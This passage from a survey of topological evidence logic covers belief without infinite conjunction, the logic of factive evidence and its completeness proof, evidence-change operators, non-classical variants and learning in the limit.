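Van Benthem and colleagues show that no similar formula defines belief if belief means what all maximal bodies of evidence support. Suppose every atomic sentence is false at every step. The program model then satisfies the same formulas about evidence, plausibility and infallible knowledge as a model with only one world. But under this definition of belief, the agent believes a contradiction in the program model and not in the one-world model.

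### Beliefs without their conjunction

Belief in relational models is closed under infinite conjunction. If an agent believes each of infinitely many propositions, then all of them are true at every accessible world, so the agent also believes their conjunction.

Belief in relational models is closed under infinite conjunction, but topological belief need not be. For example, suppose an agent's evidence about an unknown value in [0,1] consists of all the open intervals in [0,1]. The agent believes of each rational number that it is not the value, but does not believe the conjunction, that the value is irrational.

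No accessibility relation can reproduce these beliefs. The agent believes of each rational number that it is not the value, so the relation would have to make every rational number inaccessible. Only irrational numbers could then be accessible, and the agent would believe that the value is irrational. But the agent also believes of each irrational number that it is not the value, so the relation would have to make those inaccessible too. No world would then be accessible, and the agent would believe every proposition.

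The same contrast holds for knowledge. If the value is irrational, the agent knows, for each rational number, that the value is not that number, but does not know that the value is irrational. This is a reasonable description of someone who measures, because some sufficiently precise measurement rules out each rational number, but no single measurement rules out all of them.

The program example shows that the contrast can arise even in an Alexandroff space. If the program is certain to stop, the evidential topology is that of a preorder. The agent still believes, for each step, that the program will run beyond it, but does not believe the conjunction of these propositions, which is impossible. A relational model can represent this belief with the formula [∀]◇□P, but not as truth at all accessible worlds. In topological models with several agents, the failure of closure under infinite conjunction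 also distinguishes notions of common knowledge that coincide in relational models.

### Why modal formulas do not express the difference

Topological and relational belief treat infinite conjunctions differently, but this does not affect the logic of belief, because modal formulas are finite and the two kinds of belief treat finite conjunctions alike. More precisely, any formula built from □ and [∀] that is false somewhere in a topological model is also false somewhere in a finite preorder. K and B are both definable from these operators, so no formula about knowledge and belief can hold in all finite preorders and fail on [0,1], even though belief in a finite preorder is closed under all conjunctions.

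Even an infinite list of formulas does not fully describe the example. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on stand for "the value is not r" for each rational number r in turn, and let q stand for "the value is irrational". The list can include formulas for the agent believing every pₙ, q entailing every pₙ, and the agent not believing q. But a relational model with a single world, where every pₙ is true and q is false, can satisfy all of these formulas. On [0,1], no such world exists, because any number that differs from every rational is irrational. The modal language cannot express that q is the conjunction of all the pₙ.

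With quantifiers, one sentence is enough to distinguish the topological agent on [0,1] from agents in relational models where every world has the same numbers: "If the agent believes of every rational number that it is not the value, then the agent believes that no rational number is the value." This instance of the Barcan formula holds in those relational models but fails for the topological agent.

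*The McKinsey-Tarski Theorem for Topological Evidence Logics*, by Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González, proves the stronger result that S4.2 is the logic of K on each individual space whose topology comes from a measure of distance and in which no set containing just one world is open. These spaces include [0,1], the real line and the rational numbers. The paper also shows that the laws relating K and B on these spaces are exactly those of Stalnaker's system.

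They prove this by mapping the space onto a finite cofinal preorder in a way that preserves the truth of formulas. The traveller's three worlds give a simple case. Every number below 1/2 maps to o ("on time"), every number above 1/2 maps to l ("late"), and 1/2 maps to c ("cancelled"). Any dense open set contains numbers from both halves, so its image contains both o and l. The set of numbers other than 1/2 is open and dense, and it corresponds to "the train is running". The set of numbers below 1/2 corresponds to "on time", and is open but not dense.

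At 0.3, the agent therefore knows "not 1/2" but does not know "below 1/2", just as the traveller at o knows that a train is coming but does not know that it is on time. At 1/2, the agent wrongly believes "not 1/2", just as the traveller at c wrongly believes that a train is coming. If every atomic sentence has the same truth value at each number as at the world that number maps to, then so does every formula about knowledge and belief. The paper leaves open whether its completeness results extend to infinite sets of formulas.

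The interior operator also cannot express other large differences between spaces. *Separation axioms* describe how well the open sets distinguish worlds. One requires that for any two worlds, some open set contain the first but not the second. The rational numbers satisfy it, but a finite space does only if every set is open. Yet *Topological Semantics and Decidability* points out that, for any separation axiom true of the rationals, the logic of the spaces that satisfy it is still S4.

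Adding [∀] makes some properties of a space expressible. One is being *connected*, meaning that the space does not split into two non-empty open parts. A space is connected exactly when the formula [∀](□P ∨ □¬P) → ([∀]P ∨ [∀]¬P) holds for every P. The formula means that if at every world some true evidence settles whether P, then P is true everywhere or false everywhere. It holds on the real line, because any proposition true at some points and false at others has a boundary point where no interval settles whether it is true. It fails on the rational numbers when P is "the number is less than √2", because every rational lies in an interval that settles whether P, yet P is true of some rationals and false of others.

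### Gains in logic, representation and explanation

The topological approach leaves the laws of knowledge and belief unchanged. Every formula about K that holds in all cofinal preorders also holds in all topological models. For modal logic more generally, spaces offer more than preorders, which are a special case of them. *Topological completeness of logics above S4* (2013) describes topological semantics as stronger than relational semantics for logics that extend S4. Some of these logics describe a class of spaces but no class of relational models. But S4.2, S4.3 and S5, the main candidates for a logic of knowledge stronger than S4, each describe a class of relational models.

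What a topology can represent beyond a relational model depends on the number of worlds. With finitely many worlds, a relational modeller can add a list of pieces of evidence, compute the specialisation preorder, and define K and B from it. The extra information comes from the list, since the preorder contains the same information as the topology. With infinitely many worlds, the topology also distinguishes what finitely many pieces of evidence establish from what all of them together would establish. As with the two definitions of belief, this is an advantage only if the agent cannot draw conclusions from infinitely many reports at once.

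The gain in explanation is larger, and it appears even in finite models. A topological evidence model derives the accessible worlds from the evidence, so it can distinguish agents, such as the two travellers at the station, who have the same knowledge and beliefs for different reasons.

Suppose a second agent has heard three other witnesses, who say "day 2 or 3", "day 1, 2 or 3" and "day 2, 3 or 4". These witnesses do not conflict, yet on every day the second agent has the same beliefs and knowledge as the one who heard Ada, Ben and Cleo. The two agents have identical accessibility relations for K and B.

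Now suppose the letter went out on day 2, and both agents receive the true evidence "an even day". The agent with the harmonious witnesses combines it with "day 2 or 3" and comes to know "day 2", which no other evidence contradicts. For the agent who heard Ada, Ben and Cleo, however, the new evidence is misleading, and this agent no longer knows even "day 2 or 3". We cannot predict this difference from the relations for K and B, because they are the same for both agents until the news arrives.

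## Axioms, decidability and the logic of evidence change

No formula built from K, B and [∀] distinguishes the agent who heard Ada, Ben and Cleo from the one whose three witnesses agreed. A formula with □ can, because on day 2 only the first agent has true combined evidence for "day 2". Baltag and colleagues therefore base their richest logic on evidence operators. Its three basic operators, [∀], □ and □0, are enough to define all the others.

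### Defining belief and knowledge from evidence

Let [∃]P be short for ¬[∀]¬P, which means that P is true at some possible world. The definitions are:

| Operator | Definition |
|---|---|
| E0P: some piece of evidence entails P | [∃]□0P |
| EP: some combined evidence entails P | [∃]□P |
| BP: the agent believes P | [∀]◇□P |
| KP: the agent knows P | □P ∧ [∀]◇□P |
| B^Q P: the agent believes P conditional on Q | [∀](Q → ◇(Q ∧ □(Q → P))) |

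The last formula means that the part of Int(Q → P) inside Q is dense in Q. In other words, at every world where Q is true, all true evidence is compatible with Q being true while the agent has true evidence for "Q implies P".

Conditional belief can also define infallible knowledge. Baltag and colleagues note in the 2016 version of their account that [∀]P is equivalent to B^¬P ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. An agent can believe a contradiction on the assumption that P is false only if P is true at every possible world.

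### What □0 can distinguish

Whether □P is true depends only on the topology, while □0P also depends on which open sets are pieces of evidence. The agent who heard Ada, Ben and Cleo has evidence that generates the same ten open sets as that of the agent whose pieces are {1, 2}, {2}, {3}, {3, 4} and X, so the same formulas built from □ and [∀] are true for both. But on day 2, □0 holds of "day 2" only for the second agent, because a single witness told them it was day 2.

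□0 also distinguishes some agents that E0 does not. Suppose one agent has the pieces {1, 2} and X, and another has {1, 2, 3} as well. E0 holds of the same propositions for both, but on day 3 only the second has a true piece of evidence for "day 1, 2 or 3".

Even □0 does not completely determine the pieces of evidence. If an agent has the pieces {2} and {3}, adding {2, 3} changes nothing about □0, because at each world in {2, 3} one of the smaller pieces is true and supports every proposition that {2, 3} supports. In general, if P is a union of pieces, □0P is true at exactly the worlds in P, even if P is not itself a piece.

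### The logic of factive evidence

Baltag and colleagues call the logic of [∀], □ and □0 the *logic of factive evidence*. It contains S5 for [∀], S4 for □, and the following principles for □0:

| Principle | Formula | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 4 for □0 | □0P → □0□0P | A piece that supports P is true evidence for P at every world in it |
| Universality | [∀]P → □0P | X is a piece of evidence |
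| Factive evidence | □0P → □P | Every piece is also combined evidence |
| Pullout | (□0P ∧ [∀]Q) → □0(P ∧ [∀]Q) | If [∀]Q is true, it is true at every world, so adding it to P excludes nothing |
| Monotonicity rule | From P → Q, infer □0P → □0Q | Evidence for P is evidence for whatever follows from P |

Baltag and colleagues credit Pullout to van Benthem and colleagues. It makes up for a limitation of □0. In general, having a true piece of evidence for P and another for Q does not provide a single piece for "P and Q". Pullout allows the two to be joined in one safe case, where the second conjunct begins with [∀].

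This case matters because the monotonicity rule covers only logical consequences. Suppose day 5 is the only Friday among the five days. Ada's statement, "day 1 or 2", is then evidence for "not a Friday", but this depends on the calendar as well as logic. To derive it, let P be "day 1 or 2" and Q be "not a Friday". The agent has □0P and [∀](P → Q), so Pullout gives □0(P ∧ [∀](P → Q)). Since P ∧ [∀](P → Q) logically implies Q, the monotonicity rule gives □0Q.

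In a topological evidence model, the pieces of evidence generate all the open sets. The axioms require every piece to be open, but they don't require the pieces to generate all the open sets. The axioms are nevertheless complete, meaning that they prove every formula that is true in all these models. The main difficulty in proving completeness is constructing models in which the pieces do generate all the open sets.

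### Building a finite model

A formula is *consistent* if the axioms do not prove its negation. Completeness follows if every consistent formula is true at some point in some topological evidence model. If the axioms do not prove P, then not-P is consistent, so not-P is true at some point in such a model, and P is false there.

Baltag and colleagues begin with *quasi-models*, which consist of worlds, pieces of evidence, a valuation and a preorder under which every piece is upward-closed. The pieces determine □0 as usual, while □P means that P is true at every world accessible under the preorder. □P may therefore hold at a world even when no combination of pieces gives evidence for P.

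**Step 1** builds the canonical quasi-model. The consistent formula belongs to some *maximal consistent set* T₀, meaning a consistent set that becomes inconsistent if any other formula is added. The worlds are all the maximal consistent sets that contain the same formulas of the form [∀]P as T₀. World S is accessible from world T if S contains every formula P for which T contains □P. For each formula □0P that belongs to at least one world, the worlds containing it form a piece of evidence. These pieces are upward-closed because □0P → □□0P follows from the axioms.

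We then show that a formula is true at a world exactly when it belongs to that world. The proof needs Pullout for formulas that begin with □0. Suppose the piece given by □0R contains T, and every world in this piece contains P. We must show that T contains □0P.

- No world contains □0R without P, so the axioms prove that □0R, together with some formula [∀]Q in T, implies P.
- By the monotonicity rule, □0(□0R ∧ [∀]Q) implies □0P.
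- T contains □0R, and therefore □0□0R. It also contains [∀]Q, so by Pullout it contains □0(□0R ∧ [∀]Q).
- T therefore contains □0P.

The canonical quasi-model is usually infinite, so the second step, filtration, makes it finite. We choose a finite list of formulas that includes the original formula and all its parts, and merge any worlds that agree on the whole list. A list of n formulas leaves at most 2ⁿ worlds. We keep only the pieces given by formulas □0P on the list. A merged world v is accessible from a merged world w if every formula □P on the list that is true at w is also true at v. The list must also include □□0P for every □0P on it, so that the pieces remain upward-closed. Every formula on the list keeps its truth value.

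**Step 3: doubling.** The preorder may still have upward-closed sets that the pieces of evidence do not generate. Suppose there are two worlds, each with access only to itself, and p is true at the first and false at the second. If the only piece of evidence is the whole set X, then □p is true at the first world although the agent has no evidence for p, so this is not yet a topological evidence model.

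Adding {p} as a piece would make □p true for the right reason, but it would also make □0p true, which was false before. Doubling avoids this by adding a fact that appears in none of the formulas, such as whether a coin landed heads or tails, so there are now four worlds. Let one source say "heads" and another say "if heads, then p". Neither statement entails p, but together they do. If the coin landed heads and p is true, both statements are true, so □p is true and □0p is still false. Two similar statements about tails do the same for the other copy.

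In general, the construction makes two copies of each world, with the same atomic sentences true at both. For each piece e and each world y in e, there are two kinds of new piece. The first is e in one copy only. The second is the set of worlds accessible from y in that copy, together with all of e in the other copy. Their intersection is the set of worlds accessible from y in the copy used by the first piece, so every such set is combined evidence. The open sets are then exactly the upward-closed sets, and □ is the interior operator of the topology that the pieces generate. The truth of □0P does not change, because each new piece contains at least one copy of every world in e and so supports P only if e did.

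Every consistent formula is therefore true in a finite model with at most 2 × 2ⁿ worlds. So the logic has the *finite model property*, meaning that every formula it does not prove is false in some finite model. It is also *decidable*, since a computer can test any formula by checking all models up to this size. The search always ends, though there are far too many models for it to be practical. Doubling also works for infinite quasi-models, so applying it directly to the canonical quasi-model yields a model for any consistent set of formulas, even an infinite set.

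### Why the older definition of belief has no finite models

Under van Benthem and Pacuit's definition of belief, the logic lacks the finite model property, and filtration can change what the agent believes. If every atomic sentence is false at every step of the program example, then the same formulas are true at every step, so filtration merges the steps into one world. The agent believes a contradiction in the original model but not in the merged one.

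Filtration preserves topological belief because it preserves [∀] and □, which together define belief. The older logic lacks the finite model property, so a procedure that searches only finite models cannot decide it, although this alone does not make the logic undecidable.

### Single spaces that are general enough

McKinsey and Tarski showed that the real line alone refutes every formula that S4 does not prove. In *The McKinsey-Tarski Theorem for Topological Evidence Logics*, Baltag and colleagues ask which spaces do the same for topological evidence logics, and call them *generic*. The answer depends on the operators in the language:

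| Operators | Logic | Generic spaces include |
|---|---|---|
| K | S4.2 | Real line, rational numbers, Baire space, Cantor space |
| K and B | Stalnaker's system | The same |
| [∀] and K | S5 for [∀], S4 for K, [∀]P → KP, and [∃]KP → [∀]¬K¬P | Rational numbers, Baire space, Cantor space |
| [∀] and □ | S5 for [∀], S4 for □, and [∀]P → □P | The same three |
| [∀], □ and □0 | Logic of factive evidence | The same three |

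The worlds of Baire space are infinite sequences of natural numbers, and those of Cantor space are infinite sequences of zeros and ones. In both spaces, a basic open set consists of all sequences that begin with a given finite sequence.

A space that is general enough for K may not be general enough for the languages with [∀]. For these, Baltag and colleagues also require the space to be *idempotent*, which means that it has the same topological structure as two separate copies of itself. Cantor space is idempotent because the sequences that begin with 0 form one copy of the space and those that begin with 1 form the other. The rational numbers split into two such copies at √2. The real line is connected, so it is not idempotent. It is not generic for the language with [∀] and □, because the formula for connectedness holds on it but is not a theorem.

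In the language with □0, the truth of a formula can depend on which family of pieces of evidence generates the topology, and many families generate the same one. By the theorem, any formula the logic does not prove is false on the rational numbers for some valuation and some family of pieces that generates their usual topology.

### Four ways of changing evidence

Van Benthem and Pacuit introduced evidence models mainly to study how evidence changes. The 2016 paper by Baltag and colleagues adapts four of their operations. The table applies these four to the letter example, where the agent initially believes "day 2 or 3". In the first three cases, P is "an odd day".

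| Operation | Change to the model | Strongest belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Update, !P | Delete all worlds outside P, and keep what is left of each piece | Day 1 or 3 |
| Evidence addition, +P | Add P as a further piece | Day 1, 2 or 3 |
| Evidence upgrade, ⇑P | Replace each piece e with e ∪ P, and add P as a piece | An odd day |
| Combination, # | Add every non-empty intersection of finitely many pieces as a piece | Day 2 or 3 |

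After the addition, unlike after the update, Ada's and Ben's statements together still support "day 2", so the agent does not rule that day out.

Evidence upgrade makes P the most important piece of evidence, but it also expands every other piece to include all of P. No evidence then distinguishes between the worlds in P, so the agent's strongest belief is always P itself. If the agent upgrades with "not day 5", which they already believed, they lose the belief "day 2 or 3", even though it is consistent with the new evidence. This operation suits an agent who wants to start again from P, but not one who only trusts P more than the other evidence.

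Combination represents an agent who works through the evidence they already have. In the letter example, it makes {2} and {3} pieces of evidence. This affects E0 and □0 but not the topology, so knowledge and belief stay the same. Baltag and colleagues allow only finite intersections, whereas van Benthem and Pacuit also allowed infinite ones. In the program example with the extra world *never*, combining all of the infinitely many lower bounds would add the piece {*never*}, and the agent would come to believe that the program never stops.

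The 2016 paper also says that an agent's beliefs conditional on P are those they would have after adding P as evidence. The letter example contradicts this. Conditional on an odd day, the agent believes "day 1 or 3", but after adding "an odd day" as evidence they believe only "day 1, 2 or 3". Conditional beliefs instead match those the agent would have after an update with P, as long as P and the propositions believed are fixed sets of worlds. The later version states its theorem about misleading evidence in terms of evidence addition, whereas the 2016 version used conditional belief.

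### Reduction axioms

To reason about these changes, Baltag and colleagues add an operator for each of them. For example, [+P]Q means that Q is true after the agent adds P as evidence, provided that P is true at some world. A *reduction axiom* translates a statement about the situation after a change into one about the situation before it. For true evidence after an addition, the axiom is:

[+P]□Q ↔ ([∃]P → (□[+P]Q ∨ (P ∧ □(P → [+P]Q))))

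If P is true at no world, both sides are trivially true. Otherwise, the axiom follows from the definition of evidence addition in four steps:

1. [+P]□Q is true at x exactly when some combined evidence in the new model contains x and lies inside the set of worlds where Q is true after the addition. This set is the proposition [+P]Q.
2. The new model's combined evidence consists of the old combined evidence e and the non-empty intersections e ∩ P.
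3. In the first case, some old e contains x and lies inside [+P]Q. This is what □[+P]Q means at x.
4. In the second case, x belongs to both e and P, and e ∩ P lies inside [+P]Q. The last condition holds exactly when e lies inside P → [+P]Q. So P and □(P → [+P]Q) are both true at x.

The right-hand side contains [+P]Q instead of Q because adding evidence can change the truth value of a formula about evidence. Suppose P is "the letter went out on day 1, and the agent has no evidence that it did". If the agent's only evidence is X and they add P, they gain evidence that the letter went out on day 1, so P becomes false.

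The other operators and changes have similar axioms. For an upgrade with P, the axiom for □Q requires Q to be true throughout P afterwards, since every open set now includes P. For combination, [#]□0P is equivalent to □[#]P, because a single piece of evidence can now support what only combined evidence could support before.

Applying such axioms repeatedly removes every operator for evidence change from a formula. For example, [+p]Bp means that an agent who adds the atomic proposition p as evidence comes to believe it. This formula reduces to [∃]p → [∀]◇p. So if p is possible at all, the agent comes to believe it exactly when it is consistent with every piece of combined evidence they already had. This is why Loretta does not believe her accountant's letter after reading it.

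The operators for evidence change therefore do not make the language more expressive, although they often allow much shorter formulas. Completeness and decidability carry over from the logic of factive evidence, because any formula containing these operators can be translated into that logic.

Van Benthem and Pacuit had to add conditional belief and *conditional evidence* to their language before turning to evidence change. An agent has evidence for Q conditional on P if some piece of evidence is consistent with P and, together with P, entails Q. They show that their operators for evidence and belief cannot define this notion. The formula [∃](P ∧ □0(P → Q)) defines it in the language of Baltag and colleagues, who therefore do not need to add an operator for it to their three basic ones.

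Removing evidence, however, has no reduction of this kind. Suppose one agent has the pieces {2}, {3} and X, and a second agent has these and {2, 3}. If both discard every piece that entails "day 2", the second agent still has {2, 3}. On day 2, this agent has true evidence for "day 2 or 3", while the first has none. But before the removal, the two agents agree on all formulas built from [∀], □ and □0, so no such formula about their original evidence can express this difference.

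### Evidence without classical logic

All these results use classical logic, in which anyone who believes Q also believes "if P, then Q" for any P, and inconsistent beliefs imply everything. Sedlár asks whether one can still express justification by a dense open set in logics that reject such principles. This is difficult because the formula [∀]◇□P contains ◇, which is short for ¬□¬ and so depends on how negation works.

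The intuitionistic version replaces complete worlds with situations that may leave questions open. A preorder relates each situation to those that contain at least as much information. Once a proposition is true, it stays true as information grows, and every open set is upward-closed under this preorder. "Not P" is true in a situation only if P is false there and in every situation with more information. This is stronger than P being false, but the set of situations where "not P" is true has the same interior as the set where P is false. If P is false throughout an open set, "not P" is also true throughout it, because for each situation in the set, the set also contains every situation with more information.

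True evidence that P is false is therefore the same as true evidence for "not P", and [∀]◇□P expresses justification as in the classical case. Knowledge is again □P ∧ [∀]◇□P. Sedlár gives a complete set of axioms for this logic.

In relevant logic, each situation x has a partner x*, and "not P" is true at x when P is not true at x*. A situation can therefore make both P and "not P" true, or neither, so an agent may have evidence that excludes P without having evidence for "not P".

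Sedlár proves with two small models that [∀] and □ are then no longer enough. Both models have four situations, and p is true at exactly 1 and 2. Situations 1 and 3 are partners, as are 2 and 4, so "not p" is also true at exactly 1 and 2. In the first model, the only open set besides the empty set and the whole space is {1, 2}. This set is dense, so p has a justification. The second model also has the open sets {3} and {1, 2, 3}. Since p is not true at 3, the open set {3} contains no situation where p is true, so p has no justification. Yet every formula built from [∀], □ and the connectives of relevant logic is true at the same situations in both models, so no such formula can express that p has a justification.

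Sedlár therefore adds an operator □ᶜ, where □ᶜP is the interior of the complement of P and means that some true evidence excludes P. The formula □ᶜp is true at situation 3 in the second model but nowhere in the first. If ◇ᶜ abbreviates ¬□ᶜ, then [∀]◇ᶜ□P means that P has a justification. The axioms for □ᶜP describe it as the weakest open proposition incompatible with P. Sedlár proves that the resulting system is complete but leaves open whether it is decidable.

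The relevant version also changes what coherence guarantees. In the first model, {1, 2} is a justification for p, for "not p" and for their conjunction. No evidence excludes any of these propositions, so the agent is justified in believing a contradiction, though not in believing everything. A dense open set still ensures that all of the agent's beliefs are true together in some situation, but in relevant logic that situation may be contradictory.

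## What can be learned: knowability and inquiry in the limit

The agents in topological evidence models already have their evidence, and some of it may be false. Learning theory studies agents who keep observing, and it usually assumes that what they observe is true. In this setting, an open set represents something the agent could find out, and □P means that P is knowable, as in Bjorndahl and Özgün's work.

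### Verifiable, falsifiable and decidable propositions

In Kevin Kelly's terms, an open proposition is verifiable and a closed one is refutable, or falsifiable. For example, when a person measures their height, "shorter than 72 inches" is verifiable and "at least 72 inches" is falsifiable.

A proposition is *decidable* if it is both verifiable and falsifiable, so that observation can settle whether it is true. Only trivial propositions about the person's height are decidable, because the line of possible heights is connected. More propositions are decidable when evidence comes in separate steps. Suppose a machine prints an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and an agent reads the digits one at a time. The worlds are the infinite sequences, and the agent's observations are their finite initial segments, so the space is Cantor space.

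| Proposition | Topological form | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| "The third digit is 1" | Open and closed | Decide it with certainty |
| "A 1 appears" | Open, not closed | Verify it with certainty |
| "No 1 appears" | Closed, not open | Falsify it with certainty |
| "Exactly one 1 appears" | Difference of two open sets | Decide it in the limit |
| "Only finitely many 1s appear" | Countable union of closed sets | Verify it in the limit, but not decide it |

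### Deciding in the limit

In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kelly studied what agents can achieve if they give up certainty. An agent *decides P in the limit* if, in every world, they change their mind about P only finitely often and their final opinion is correct. They need not know when they have reached their final opinion.

To decide whether exactly one 1 appears, the agent can answer "no" at first, switch to "yes" at the first 1, and return to "no" at the second, changing their mind at most twice. If the sequence contains exactly one 1, the agent is right from the moment it appears but never certain, since another 1 could always follow.

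The number of mind changes has a topological counterpart. Suppose an agent starts with "no" and changes their mind at most n times. Let Uₖ be the set of worlds where they change it at least k times. Each Uₖ is open, because every change happens after finitely many digits. The agent's final answer is "yes" exactly where the number of changes is odd, so P consists of U₁ without U₂, together with U₃ without U₄, and so on.

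Conversely, given n open sets, each included in the one before, an agent can decide the proposition built from them in this way with at most n changes. The agent counts how many of the sets the digits so far have established, and answers "yes" when the number is odd. For "exactly one 1", the two open sets are "at least one 1" and "at least two 1s".

An agent's first answer affects how many times they may have to change it. An agent who starts with "yes" may have to change three times, because a long run of 0s must eventually make them switch to "no", and the first and second 1 then each require another change. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* treats such avoidable changes as needless complexity, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, and builds an account of shared knowledge on methods that avoid them.

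Some propositions are decidable in the limit even though no fixed number of changes of mind is enough to decide them. One is "the number of 1s is odd, and no greater than the position of the first 1". The agent can answer "yes" whenever the number of 1s so far is odd and not too large, and "no" otherwise. But if the first 1 is the thousandth digit, the agent may change its answer a thousand times.

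No method decides "only finitely many 1s appear", even in the limit. Suppose an agent had such a method, and let the machine print 0s until the agent answers "yes". The agent must eventually do so, because otherwise the 0s would continue forever and the agent would be wrong. The machine then prints a 1, followed by 0s until the agent answers "yes" again, and so on. The resulting sequence contains infinitely many 1s, but the agent never settles on "no".

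They can still *verify* the proposition in the limit, which means that they settle on "yes" if and only if it is true. For example, they can answer "yes" whenever the latest digit is 0.

*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* gives an example in which an agent can settle on a true proposition that no method decides in the limit. Alice must keep enough collateral in an account, and Bob can check it at every step. The proposition "from some point on, the account always has enough" is not decidable in the limit, for the same reason as "only finitely many 1s appear". But Bob can decide in the limit the stronger proposition that the account always has enough after at most two shortfalls. If the account starts with enough, he answers "yes" and changes his mind at most five times, twice for each of the first two shortfalls and once for a third.

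If there is only one shortfall, Bob settles on the stronger proposition, and so also on the weaker one it entails. He then has a stable true belief in a proposition he could not have decided in every case. But if Alice's account recovers for good after a third shortfall, Bob ends up answering "no" to the stronger proposition and has no stable belief in the weaker one.

### Which questions are solvable?

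Science often asks questions with more than two answers. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) defines an *inductive problem* as a set of worlds, a finite or countable family of observable properties, and a question that divides the worlds into mutually exclusive answers. The agent receives an endless stream of true observations, and every observable truth follows from finitely many of them. The problem is *solvable* if some method settles on the correct answer in every world, whatever order the observations arrive in.

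A set is *locally closed* if it is the intersection of an open set and a closed set. For example, "exactly one 1 appears" is locally closed. Baltag and colleagues prove that a problem is solvable exactly when its answers, divided into smaller ones if necessary, form a finite or countable list of locally closed sets.

Such a list is sufficient. Suppose each answer on the list is the intersection of an open set U and a closed set C. At every stage, the agent chooses the first answer on the list for which the observations have established U and have not refuted C. From some stage on, the true answer always meets this test. Only finitely many answers come before it, and all of them are false. For each one, either U is false and the agent never establishes it, or C is false and the agent eventually refutes it. The agent therefore eventually chooses the true answer and never switches away from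 it.

The proof that the condition is necessary uses *locking sequences*. Suppose a method solves the problem, and take any world where answer A is true. Some finite sequence of observations true in that world must lock the method onto A, meaning that the method keeps answering A whatever further true observations it receives. Otherwise we could keep extending the observations into a stream that includes everything observable in that world but on which the method stops answering A infinitely often, so the method would fail.

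For each finite sequence, the set of worlds where it locks the method onto A is locally closed. Let O be the set of worlds where all observations in the sequence are true, and let x be a world in O and in the closure of the set of locked worlds. Any further observations true at x are also true at some locked world, so they cannot make the method abandon A, and x is therefore locked too. There are countably many finite sequences of observations, so A is a countable union of locally closed sets.

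The question "How many 1s appear in the machine's output?" is not solvable if "infinitely many" is a possible answer. If the agent knows that the number is finite, the question is solvable, because they can always answer with the number of 1s seen so far. "Which sequence is it?" is not solvable, because there are uncountably many answers.

A space is *learnable* if the most demanding question about it, which world is actual, is solvable. By the theorem, this holds exactly when the space has at most countably many worlds and each single world is locally closed. The program example with the extra world *never* shows that a countable space can fail to be learnable. If the agent can observe only that the program has not stopped before step n, then {*never*} is not locally closed. Every observation compatible with *never* is also compatible with some later stopping step. If the agent can also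 observe the program stopping, the space becomes learnable. The agent can assume that the program never stops until they see it stop, and so change their mind at most once.

### Learning by conditioning

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who introduced it in a 1985 paper. Its postulates are meant to describe rational changes of belief, but some critics had argued that they hinder learning. Baltag and colleagues test this criticism with agents who learn by *conditioning*. Each agent starts with a *prior*, which ranks all the worlds by plausibility on a single scale. Each observation rules out worlds, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the sufficiently plausible worlds that remain.

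Conditioning is a universal method, in the sense that for every solvable problem there is a prior with which conditioning solves it. The AGM postulates therefore do not prevent learning in the limit. But the theorem does not specify which prior an agent should choose, and a suitable prior can be surprising in two ways.

First, the agent may need opinions about matters that the question does not mention. We can interpret a counterexample by Konstantin Genin as a story about a leak in a cellar. The cellar has one of two kinds of alarm. One kind eventually rings if and only if there is a leak, and the other eventually rings if and only if there is no leak. The agent can see which kind is installed and can hear it ring, but cannot observe that it will never ring.

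Suppose the prior ranks only the two answers. An agent who considers a leak more plausible will keep believing in one if the first kind of alarm is installed and there is no leak. An agent who considers "no leak" more plausible makes the opposite mistake with the second kind. If both answers are equally plausible, a silent alarm leaves the agent undecided forever. Ranking silence as more plausible than ringing solves the problem. The agent then takes silence to mean that there is no leak if the alarm is of the first kind and that there is a leak if it is of the second, and changes their mind if the alarm rings.

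Second, the prior may need to lack a most plausible world. Suppose the program is certain to stop, and the agent can observe only upper bounds of the form "the program stops by step n". They can learn the exact step by always choosing the lowest bound observed so far. To reach this answer by conditioning, they must consider every step more plausible than all earlier ones. If some step m were among the most plausible and the program stopped later, no upper bound would rule m out, so the agent would never come to believe the correct step.

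Before the first observation, this agent has the same beliefs as the earlier agent whose only evidence was lower bounds, and these beliefs cannot all be true. Baltag and colleagues compare this to an infinite lottery paradox and describe it as an unavoidable drawback of universality. They leave open whether universality is worth this drawback. It seems fairly minor in this case, since the first upper bound already makes the agent's beliefs jointly consistent.

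### Justified belief need not lead to the truth

An agent who learns by conditioning is a special case of the agent in a topological evidence model. Suppose that for each world, the agent in the evidence model has a piece of evidence consisting of that world and all worlds at least as plausible. These pieces are nested, so they never conflict. The agent has a justification for P exactly when some piece entails P, which is also when the conditioning agent believes P. If both agents update on each observation by deleting the worlds it rules out, they continue to have the same beliefs. So for every solvable problem, some initial stock of evidence leads an agent with justified beliefs to the truth.

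Other evidence, however, can leave an agent with a false belief forever. Consider two agents who watch the machine print digits and want to know whether a 1 will appear. One starts with a source that says "no 1 will appear", and the other with a source that says "a 1 will appear". Both have a justification for what their source says. If a 1 appears, both end up believing the truth. If the machine prints only 0s, the second agent continues to believe that a 1 will appear, because no finite number of 0s contradicts this. At every stage, this belief is false but coherent with all their evidence.

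A justification must fit the evidence the agent has now, but a learning method must also be able to correct its mistakes later. The first agent can do this because, if "no 1 will appear" is false, it will eventually see a 1.

The problem is worse when the density requirement applies directly to possible observations. In Cantor space, "a 1 appears" is open and dense, because any finite sequence of digits can be followed by a 1. An agent who believes every proposition that includes a dense open set of possible observations therefore believes that a 1 will appear, however many 0s they have seen, and never corrects this belief if every digit is 0. Belief takes this form in Bjorndahl and Özgün's strongest system, so agents there can fail to settle on the answer to a question that is solvable with a single change of mind.

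It also matters that the observations are updates. If the first agent only added "the third digit is 1" to their other evidence, they would still have the contradictory evidence "no 1 will appear", and could never come to believe that a 1 appears. True observations correct a false belief only if the agent trusts them more than the evidence behind the belief.

### A dynamic logic for learning theory

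*On the Path to the Truth* (Vargas Sandoval, 2020) points out that ordinary relational models cannot express potential evidence. In 1992, Lawrence Moss and Rohit Parikh introduced a logic that can, with an operator for "epistemic effort", such as making a more precise measurement. Their logic evaluates a formula at a world together with the agent's current information, a set of worlds that further observations can shrink. The agent knows P if P is true in every world in this set.

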